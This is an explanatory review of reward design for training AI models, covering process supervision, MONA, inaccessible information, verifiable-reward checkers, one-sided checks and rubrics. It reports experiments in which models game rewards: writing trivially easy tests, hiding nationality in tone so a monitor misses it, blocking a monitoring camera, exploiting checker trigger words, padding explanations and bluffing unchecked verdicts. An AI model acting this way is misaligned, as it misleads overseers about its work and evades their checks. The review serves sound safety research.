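Another response is to reward the steps of a task instead of its result. Stuhlmüller and Byun made this case in *The spectrum* (2022), written for Ought, a research organisation that was building AI tools for reasoning. They note that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. Similarly, a developer could divide a literature review into steps, such as finding studies and checking each for bias, and train a system on people's judgments of each step.

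This approach works when results are unavailable, as with a forecast for the next thirty years, and it gives the system no final score to manipulate. The main drawback is that developers will be under pressure to train the whole system on a single measure of results, because doing so can almost always improve that measure further. Systems trained as a whole had already outperformed systems built from separately designed steps in image recognition and language processing.

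Rewarding a model for steps that people approve of doesn't always reduce its performance. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that models performed significantly better with feedback on each step of a solution than with feedback on the final answer alone, even when the researchers judged the solutions by their final answers. Mathematics suits this kind of feedback because a competent reader can often tell whether a step is valid without knowing how the solution ends.

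Rewarding individual steps isn't enough if the system can still use one step to set up a higher reward later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, therefore also change what training maximises. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its immediate reward plus the rewards expected to follow:

*r*<sub>t</sub> + γ*r*<sub>t+1</sub> + γ²*r*<sub>t+2</sub> + …,

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", uses only

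*r*<sub>t</sub> + *A*<sub>t</sub>,

where *A*<sub>t</sub> is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three settings, giving both the same rewards for each step. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator rewarded it for correct tests but did not check whether they covered the whole task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. Its reward was higher than with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

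In the second setting, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to approve each loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers set up the task so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. For example, it described the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English instead of Welsh. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality almost never flagged the rewrites. With MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

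The penalty probably did not lead the model to use this code. When the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead, ordinary training gave much the same result, perhaps because the model already tended to leave nationality out.

The third setting was a simple grid on which an agent had to push one block into a hole, which ended the task. With a long enough planning horizon, the agent learned to block the camera monitoring the hole and push in two blocks for double the reward, but an agent trained with MONA did not.

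These tests were small and designed to make such behaviour possible. Both language tasks had two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is much weaker than current models. But the tests show that a method can avoid this kind of cheating even when the overseer can't detect it.

A model trained with MONA would probably not learn strategies that work for reasons no overseer can foresee, such as the Go program AlphaGo's "Move 37," which experts at first took for a mistake. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, so a model could still flatter its overseer or write code that just returns a test's expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

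Farquhar and colleagues' results also conflict with the case for hindsight. In the loan setting, they had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and based approval on that simulated outcome. The model in training still learned to convey nationality through tone, as it had before, because this led the copy to make decisions that earned more reward. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer, not on what happens as a result.

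However, immediate approval misled the shoppers. The better choice seems to depend on which judgment the system can distort more easily. The chatbot can't change whether a television has 8K resolution, so waiting for the result makes the rating more reliable. An agent that controls the camera or writes its own tests can corrupt the evidence of its results, so approval in advance is safer.

### What people would believe and what is true

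People can't check the answers to some questions, even after the fact. *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts what a person named Alice will say next. Anyone can compare the model's predictions with what she says. To make those predictions, the model may have built a detailed picture of what Alice is thinking, but nobody can check a statement about her thoughts in the same way.

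Christiano calls information *accessible* if people can check it, or if the simplest model that provides checkable information also provides it. Other information is inaccessible. For example, the contents of a bank statement are accessible, but the amount of money the account holder really has may not be. Similarly, people can more easily find out whether an argument is convincing than whether it is correct.

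Suppose a developer uses people's ratings to train this model to answer questions about Alice's thoughts. The resulting system might report what the model has inferred, or it might predict which answer the raters will find most believable. If raters judge 100 answers and share a false belief about five of them, the truthful system may get low ratings on those five, while the system that predicts beliefs can get high ratings on all 100. If the raters have no false beliefs, both systems get the same ratings, so training still doesn't favor the truthful one.

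Christiano suspects that training may favour predicting what raters believe, because that could be simpler to learn. A capable model already predicts things people can check, and what raters will approve is another such thing. To report Alice's thoughts, the model would also have to learn to translate its internal representation into words.

A chatbot trained on ratings may learn to predict opinions but present them as fact, whereas the proposed system would openly predict experts' opinions about coma patients.

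The argument is informal, and Christiano thought there was a reasonable chance it had a gap. Reporting the truth may take less computation than working out the truth and then deciding what to say. Researchers may also learn to tell the two systems apart by examining their internal workings, or use earlier versions of a model to check later ones. Christiano did not consider any of these a clear solution. A developer can avoid the problem by rewarding only answers that people can check, but the system then gets no direct training on the questions people are least able to answer.

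## Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can replace the human rater. It can compare the last line of a mathematical solution with an answer key, run a model's code on a set of tests, or confirm that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules. A training reward computed this way is called a *verifiable reward*. The developer wants a model that reasons well or writes good software, but deliberately rewards a narrower target, such as a matching answer, passed tests or an accepted proof.

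In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of how such checks go wrong. They trace the term to the training recipe for the language model Tülu 3, and its popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Laboratories adopted these rewards because they are cheap, need no human ratings and seemed hard to game. An answer key also applies to any reply, however unusual, whereas a reward model can become less reliable as training makes the language model's replies less like those that people compared.

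The target is recorded only for tasks where someone can write an answer key, a test suite or a formal statement. Even for those tasks, these checks don't fully determine what to reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that developers may also care about a reply's style, consistency or length.

### What a passing check leaves out

A program that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a model that reaches the right number through faulty steps. Whether that counts as an error depends on what the developer meant to reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Helff and colleagues in which models had to find a general rule that explained labelled examples, but the checker tested only the labels the rule predicted. Models trained with verifiable rewards often listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

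Software tests cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test. When researchers increased the number of tests in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80-fold, models' pass rates fell by up to 29%. In another reviewed study, Rajan searched for wrong solutions that would still pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, and found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. But added tests can be defective too. When a language model wrote extra tests to close such gaps, 62% of them rejected the correct repair.

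Formal proofs are the strictest case. The proof checker Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it doesn't check whether the statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone stating a theorem about large even numbers mistypes a condition, so that the theorem covers only even numbers above 10 and below 5. No such number exists, so the statement is vacuously true and Lean accepts a trivial proof. An audit of five collections of Lean problems recorded 4,833 findings, including vacuous statements like this one, which inflate scores, and unprovable statements, which lower them.

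A mathematician can usually read a statement much faster than they could check its proof, so this gap is manageable for a single famous theorem. It is harder to manage in training, which may use many thousands of statements that a program translated from ordinary language. In one system that translated answers into Lean before proving them, 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct.

### How checker errors weaken the signal

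Checkers also make ordinary mistakes. A program that compares text may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". One audit tested four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers on the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the key. The configurations accepted between 54% and 95% of them.

Let ρ<sup>+</sup> be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong replies that the checker accepts, and ρ<sup>−</sup> the false-negative rate, the share of correct replies that it rejects. If an accepted reply earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, a correct reply earns 1 − ρ<sup>−</sup> on average and a wrong one earns ρ<sup>+</sup>. The difference is

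*J* = 1 − ρ<sup>+</sup> − ρ<sup>−</sup>.

GRPO, a common training method, samples a group of replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a share *q* of the replies are correct, the average reward is ρ<sup>+</sup> + *Jq*. A correct reply is then *J*(1 − *q*) above the average and a wrong reply is *Jq* below it, so *J* measures how strongly the reward separates correct replies from wrong ones. *J* is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that gives no information. If it is negative, training favours wrong answers. Standard GRPO then divides these differences by the spread of rewards in the group.

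Gupta and Joshi give error rates for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

| Checker | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

In a group where half of the replies are correct, a correct reply therefore scores 0.45 above the group's average with the rule checker and 0.25 above it with the judge.

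Across the reviewed studies, rules that match answers mostly err by rejecting correct replies in unexpected formats, while language-model judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. Both patterns have exceptions. For example, one reward model accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. Rule checkers also do much worse outside mathematics. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers, so *J* was at most 0.58 even if they never accepted a wrong one.

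### Random errors and errors that a model can learn

The formula assumes that a checker's mistakes depend only on whether a reply is correct. Such mistakes don't favour any particular kind of wrong reply, so they largely cancel out. The model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly.

Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions. This lowers *J* to 0.2, but the model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. When half of the rewards were reversed, which makes *J* zero, the model learned nothing.

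Other results are less reassuring. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although a *J* of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. Qwen models' scores on MATH-500 may also be inflated. When given the first 60% of each problem, a related Qwen model could reproduce the rest for more than half of the problems, so it had probably seen those problems in training. Completely random rewards raised that model's accuracy by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards, while Llama models trained on random rewards gained little or got worse. Testing a reward with Qwen models on MATH-500 can therefore make a poor reward look good.

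Random errors can also lower the final result if training stops after a fixed number of steps. False positives seem to lower it more than false negatives do. In a programming experiment with *J* at 0.3, a model's final score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives, 16.0 when most were false negatives, and 20.8 with a perfect checker.

A checker's errors are far more dangerous if the model can learn to cause them. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any reply containing a certain trigger word. The share of correct answers ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. With a different trigger, it stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this harm, because using it brought too little reward.

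The signal formula does not reveal this problem. Suppose that one wrong reply in 1,000 contains a trigger at the start of training. The false-positive rate is then 0.1%, and *J* is 0.999. But each of those replies receives the full reward, so it scores above the average of any group in which other replies fail. Training then makes the trigger more common, which raises the false-positive rate.

Language-model judges have such weaknesses even when no one plants them. In one training run, 94% of the model's outputs shrank to the same stock phrase, which the judge accepted as an answer. When Li and colleagues trained models with another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed. Retraining the judge on the triggers they had found prevented these collapses, but a new search found other triggers that fooled the retrained judge 9% to 31% of the time.

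Using a perfect checker part of the time is also only a partial remedy. In the arithmetic experiments, a perfect check on every tenth step delayed training instead of letting it stall. Preventing a collapse required a perfect check on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

Some systematic errors do little harm because the model cannot exploit them. Incomplete tests for short Python problems raised one model's training reward by 8.4 points without changing its accuracy on better tests, and the share of wrong code that the incomplete tests rewarded did not grow over 800 steps. The harm from an error therefore depends on whether a model can find and reproduce it, which varies with the model as well as the checker. However, 44 of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and few trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters.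 None trained agents on long tasks, although audits have found many loopholes in the tests for such tasks.

### When a program can confirm only one of two answers

Some checks work in only one direction. A test can show that a program has a bug, but passing every test doesn't show that the program has none. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what a model learns from such a check.

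In one experiment, a model was given a short Python function and a description of what it should do. The model could call the function buggy and give an input on which it fails, or call it correct. The reward was *r* for a bug that the checking program confirmed, zero for a claimed bug that it could not confirm, and *b* for the verdict "correct". That verdict was never checked, so the model received *b* even when it called a buggy function correct. Under this scheme, a function counts as correct unless the model proves it buggy, much as untested patients count as healthy in some records.

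Suppose *k* of *n* replies to a buggy program bluff and the others try to find the bug, succeeding with probability *p*. The group's average reward is [*kb* + (*n* − *k*)*pr*] / *n*, so a bluff beats the average by

[(*n* − *k*) / *n*] × (*b* − *pr*).

Whatever the mix of replies, training favours the honest attempt if *pr* is larger than *b* and the bluff if it is smaller. Honesty, defined here as the share of buggy programs that the model calls buggy, should therefore survive if *r*/*b* is above 1/*p*. One of the models found a valid counterexample in 73.5% of its attempts before training, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be more than about 1.36 times the reward for the unchecked verdict. If the reward is 1 for "correct" and 1.2 for a confirmed bug, the average reward for an attempt is 0.88, and training favours the bluff. Raising the reward for a confirmed bug to 1.5 increases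 that average to 1.10, and training favours the honest attempt.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run above it ended in collapse, but they located the threshold only roughly for code. Both code models collapsed when the reward was 5% below the threshold and stayed honest when it was twice the threshold. At 1.25 times the threshold, honesty first fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended.

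This dip occurred because half of the programs in training were correct, and learning to label them correct also made the model label buggy programs correct more often. The effect faded once the model's labels for the correct programs stopped changing.

The same spillover works in reverse if a confirmed bug pays too much. The table shows how often each model recognised correct programs.

| Pay for a confirmed bug | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Phi-3.5-mini |
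|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 74% |
| Twice the threshold | 79% | 78% |
| Three times the threshold | 45% | 52% |

At three times the threshold, the models called 93% and 87% of buggy programs buggy, but they also called about half of the correct programs buggy. They were never rewarded for these false positives, because no input could confirm a bug that didn't exist. But the reward for finding real bugs was large enough to change their verdicts on other programs too. A developer who measured only how many bugs the models caught would have missed the false positives. Each figure comes from a single training run.

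A check also helps a model improve. The researchers showed this with a control they call a lottery, which rewarded bug reports, or the equivalent in the logic puzzles, at random, with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training. The average reward was therefore the same at first, but better answers did not increase it. In one set of logic puzzles, with the reward set 5% below the threshold, all four runs with the real check recovered and ended 68% to 85% honest, while all four lottery runs collapsed. With the real check, the success rate rose from 77% to about 86%, which was enough to make the reward for honest attempts higher than for bluffs.

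The models that collapsed on these puzzles could still tell true answers from false ones. A simple classifier, which the researchers had fitted to the models' internal activations before the training, separated the two kinds of puzzle afterward with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. The models represented the right answer but gave the one that was rewarded, as Christiano feared systems trained on human ratings would do. These models had fewer than four billion parameters, and nobody has tested the threshold on much larger ones.

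The same arithmetic applies to rewards for admitting ignorance. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. A model that is right with probability *p* earns more on average by answering as long as λ is below *p*/(1 − *p*), which is about 2.3 when *p* is 70%. If λ is higher, "I don't know" earns more on average, and the model learns to say it even for questions it could answer.

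### Checking the reasons as well as the answer

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a program can grade a model's reasons, which isn't possible in most tasks. Small language models had to explain why an access policy had allowed or blocked a request, such as an AI agent's attempt to use a tool. Each request had ten features, including the user's role and level of authorisation, with 124,416 possible combinations. A program could therefore check every combination and list the smallest sets of features that determined each decision.

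The exact score, before small penalties for long replies or a wrong decision, is

*F*<sub>1</sub> = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of cited features that belong to any of these smallest sets, and *R* is the largest share of one such set that the model cited. Suppose three features settle a decision, and the model cites them along with five irrelevant ones. Then *P* is 3/8, *R* is 1 and the score is 0.55. A looser checker that asks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision would give full marks.

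The researchers trained the same model with the exact checker and with seven kinds of flawed checker. Throughout training, they tracked the model's exact score, which started at 0.731. Where the table gives two figures, they come from separate runs.

| Checker used in training | Exact score at the end | Features cited, start to end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 to 3.9, 4.0 to 3.8 |
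| Only whether the cited features are enough | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 to 7.5, 5.1 to 8.6 |
| Only *R*, with no penalty for extra features | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Only whether the decision is right | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
| Each feature misread 5% of the time | 0.821 | 4.7 to 3.8 |
| Each feature misread 30% of the time | 0.641 | 5.1 to 4.5 |
| Outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | 5.0 to 3.3, 4.1 to 4.5 |
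| Language-model judge | 0.865 | 5.3 to 4.2 |

The model learned to pad its explanations when trained with either of the two checkers that ignored irrelevant features. In one of these training runs, the checker's score on new cases was 0.94, but the exact score was 0.667.

The checker that looked only at the decision failed for another reason. The model's decisions were nearly always right from the start, so all the replies in a group usually earned the same reward and none of them beat the average. In 137 of 150 training steps, the model had nothing to learn from. A reward for correct final answers can likewise stop improving a model's reasoning once the answers are mostly right.

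The outdated policy and the language-model judge did no measurable harm, because they usually still ranked better explanations above worse ones. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest measuring this before training, by running a checker on pairs of explanations whose exact scores are known and counting how often it ranks the worse one higher. The checker that used only the decision was wrong for 50% of pairs, the same as chance. The checker that tested whether the cited features were enough was wrong for 21%, and the judge for 9%. At the same error rate, checkers that scored explanations too high did more damage than those that scored them too low.

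The size of the damage is uncertain. In ten further runs with different models and software, the checker that allowed padding always led to a lower exact score than the exact checker did, but the gap was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original experiment. The researchers tested several explanations for this difference, but none accounted for it.

The exact score was also less reliable on new material. On real, publicly available access policies, one of the models that had learned to pad got the highest *F*<sub>1</sub>, 0.779, by citing nearly every feature, but its precision, *P*, was tied for the lowest.

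### Rubrics for work that has no answer key

No program can work out whether a medical explanation is clear or an essay is persuasive. For such tasks, developers increasingly write a *rubric*, a list of criteria such as "tells the patient when to seek urgent care". The rubric divides a broad outcome into narrower targets that are easier to judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a language model judges each criterion separately and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the reply meets.

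Developers can also combine a rubric with an answer key. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, the basic reward is

*R* = α*R*<sub>ans</sub> + (1 − α)*R*<sub>rub</sub>,

where *R*<sub>ans</sub> is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, *R*<sub>rub</sub> is the weighted share of criteria met, and α sets the balance. With α at 0.5, a right answer that meets 60% of the weighted criteria earns 0.8, and a wrong answer that meets all of them earns 0.5. Certain serious faults cancel the credit altogether.

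A rubric can fail because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the list leaves something out. Gupta and Joshi report error rates for a fairly weak judge, measured against a panel of stronger models. On medical criteria, it had 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives, which gives a *J* of 0.83. On science criteria, *J* was 0.76. Both values are higher than the mathematics judge's 0.50, although the tasks aren't comparable. But when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the reply did not meet grew from 39% to 65%.

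There was no such growth with a stronger judge. But on 78% of prompts, other language models that compared whole replies without seeing the rubric preferred the reply from the model before training. Those language models may have had their own biases, but the result suggests that training had improved the qualities listed in the rubric while making others worse, a problem that a more accurate judge can't correct.

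Using a measure of quality not used in training, *Rubric Dropout* also found that models exploited rubric rewards. Its remedy is to leave out a random selection of the criteria at each step, so that a model can't rely on a few stock features that satisfy generic criteria. If all the criteria carry equal weight, though, a reply's average score over many such selections is the same as its score on the full list. Leaving criteria out may make a shortcut harder to learn, but it doesn't add any criteria that the rubric lacks.

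Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *QUBRIC* that open-ended questions tend to produce vague rubric criteria. Asking for narrower questions made matters worse, because the new questions referred to invented material that no model could verify. Every reply then failed, so the training had no signal. Their method uses key points from a more capable model to rewrite each question as a concrete scenario before writing the criteria. This gives the model something to learn from, but a model trained on well-specified scenarios may still struggle when a user's question is vague.

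### Whether the gains carry over to work that nobody can check

Training on checkable tasks matters much more if it also improves other tasks. The hope is that a model that learns to plan, notice its mistakes and try another approach in mathematics will do the same in work that no program can grade.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has some of the best recent evidence. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on tasks relevant to AI research. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the length of the tasks leading models can complete, measured by how long they take people, is doubling about every 3.6 months. Success on most of these tasks is easy to check.

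METR also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff considered none of the designs useful for their own work, but the models had improved at this task. METR had rated models "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and it rated newer ones such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

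So models are getting better at hard-to-check work but still lag on it, which is consistent with partial carry-over. But companies also train their models on human ratings and rubrics, and any of these could have produced the improvement. The remaining gap may also have causes other than the choice of reward. OpenAI found that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original, more checkable tasks, but the employees' tasks were also harder.

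A cleaner test would train two copies of a model, one with checkable tasks and one without, and compare them on work that people score. The closest results among these studies are small and mixed. Arunkumar and colleagues trained models with the exact checker on invented access policies, then tested them on real ones. The models scored 0.740 and 0.745, against 0.728 for the starting model, a difference that could be due to chance. Training with a checker can also make a model worse at other tasks. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training a small Llama model with an error-prone mathematics checker lowered its score on a separate test of general ability from 73.9 to 43.9.

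Some evidence favours training on both kinds of task. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes experiments in which combining verifiable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone. If practice on checkable questions carried over completely to open-ended ones, adding the rubrics should have made little difference.

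Carry-over is hard to measure for the same reason that it is hard to train for. METR's staff had to read the test designs themselves because a program could not score them, and the evaluation includes only a few such tasks. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, said that tasks of this kind are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". A developer can check within hours whether a new model solves more problems with known answers, but may need months of expert reading to learn whether its judgment has improved.
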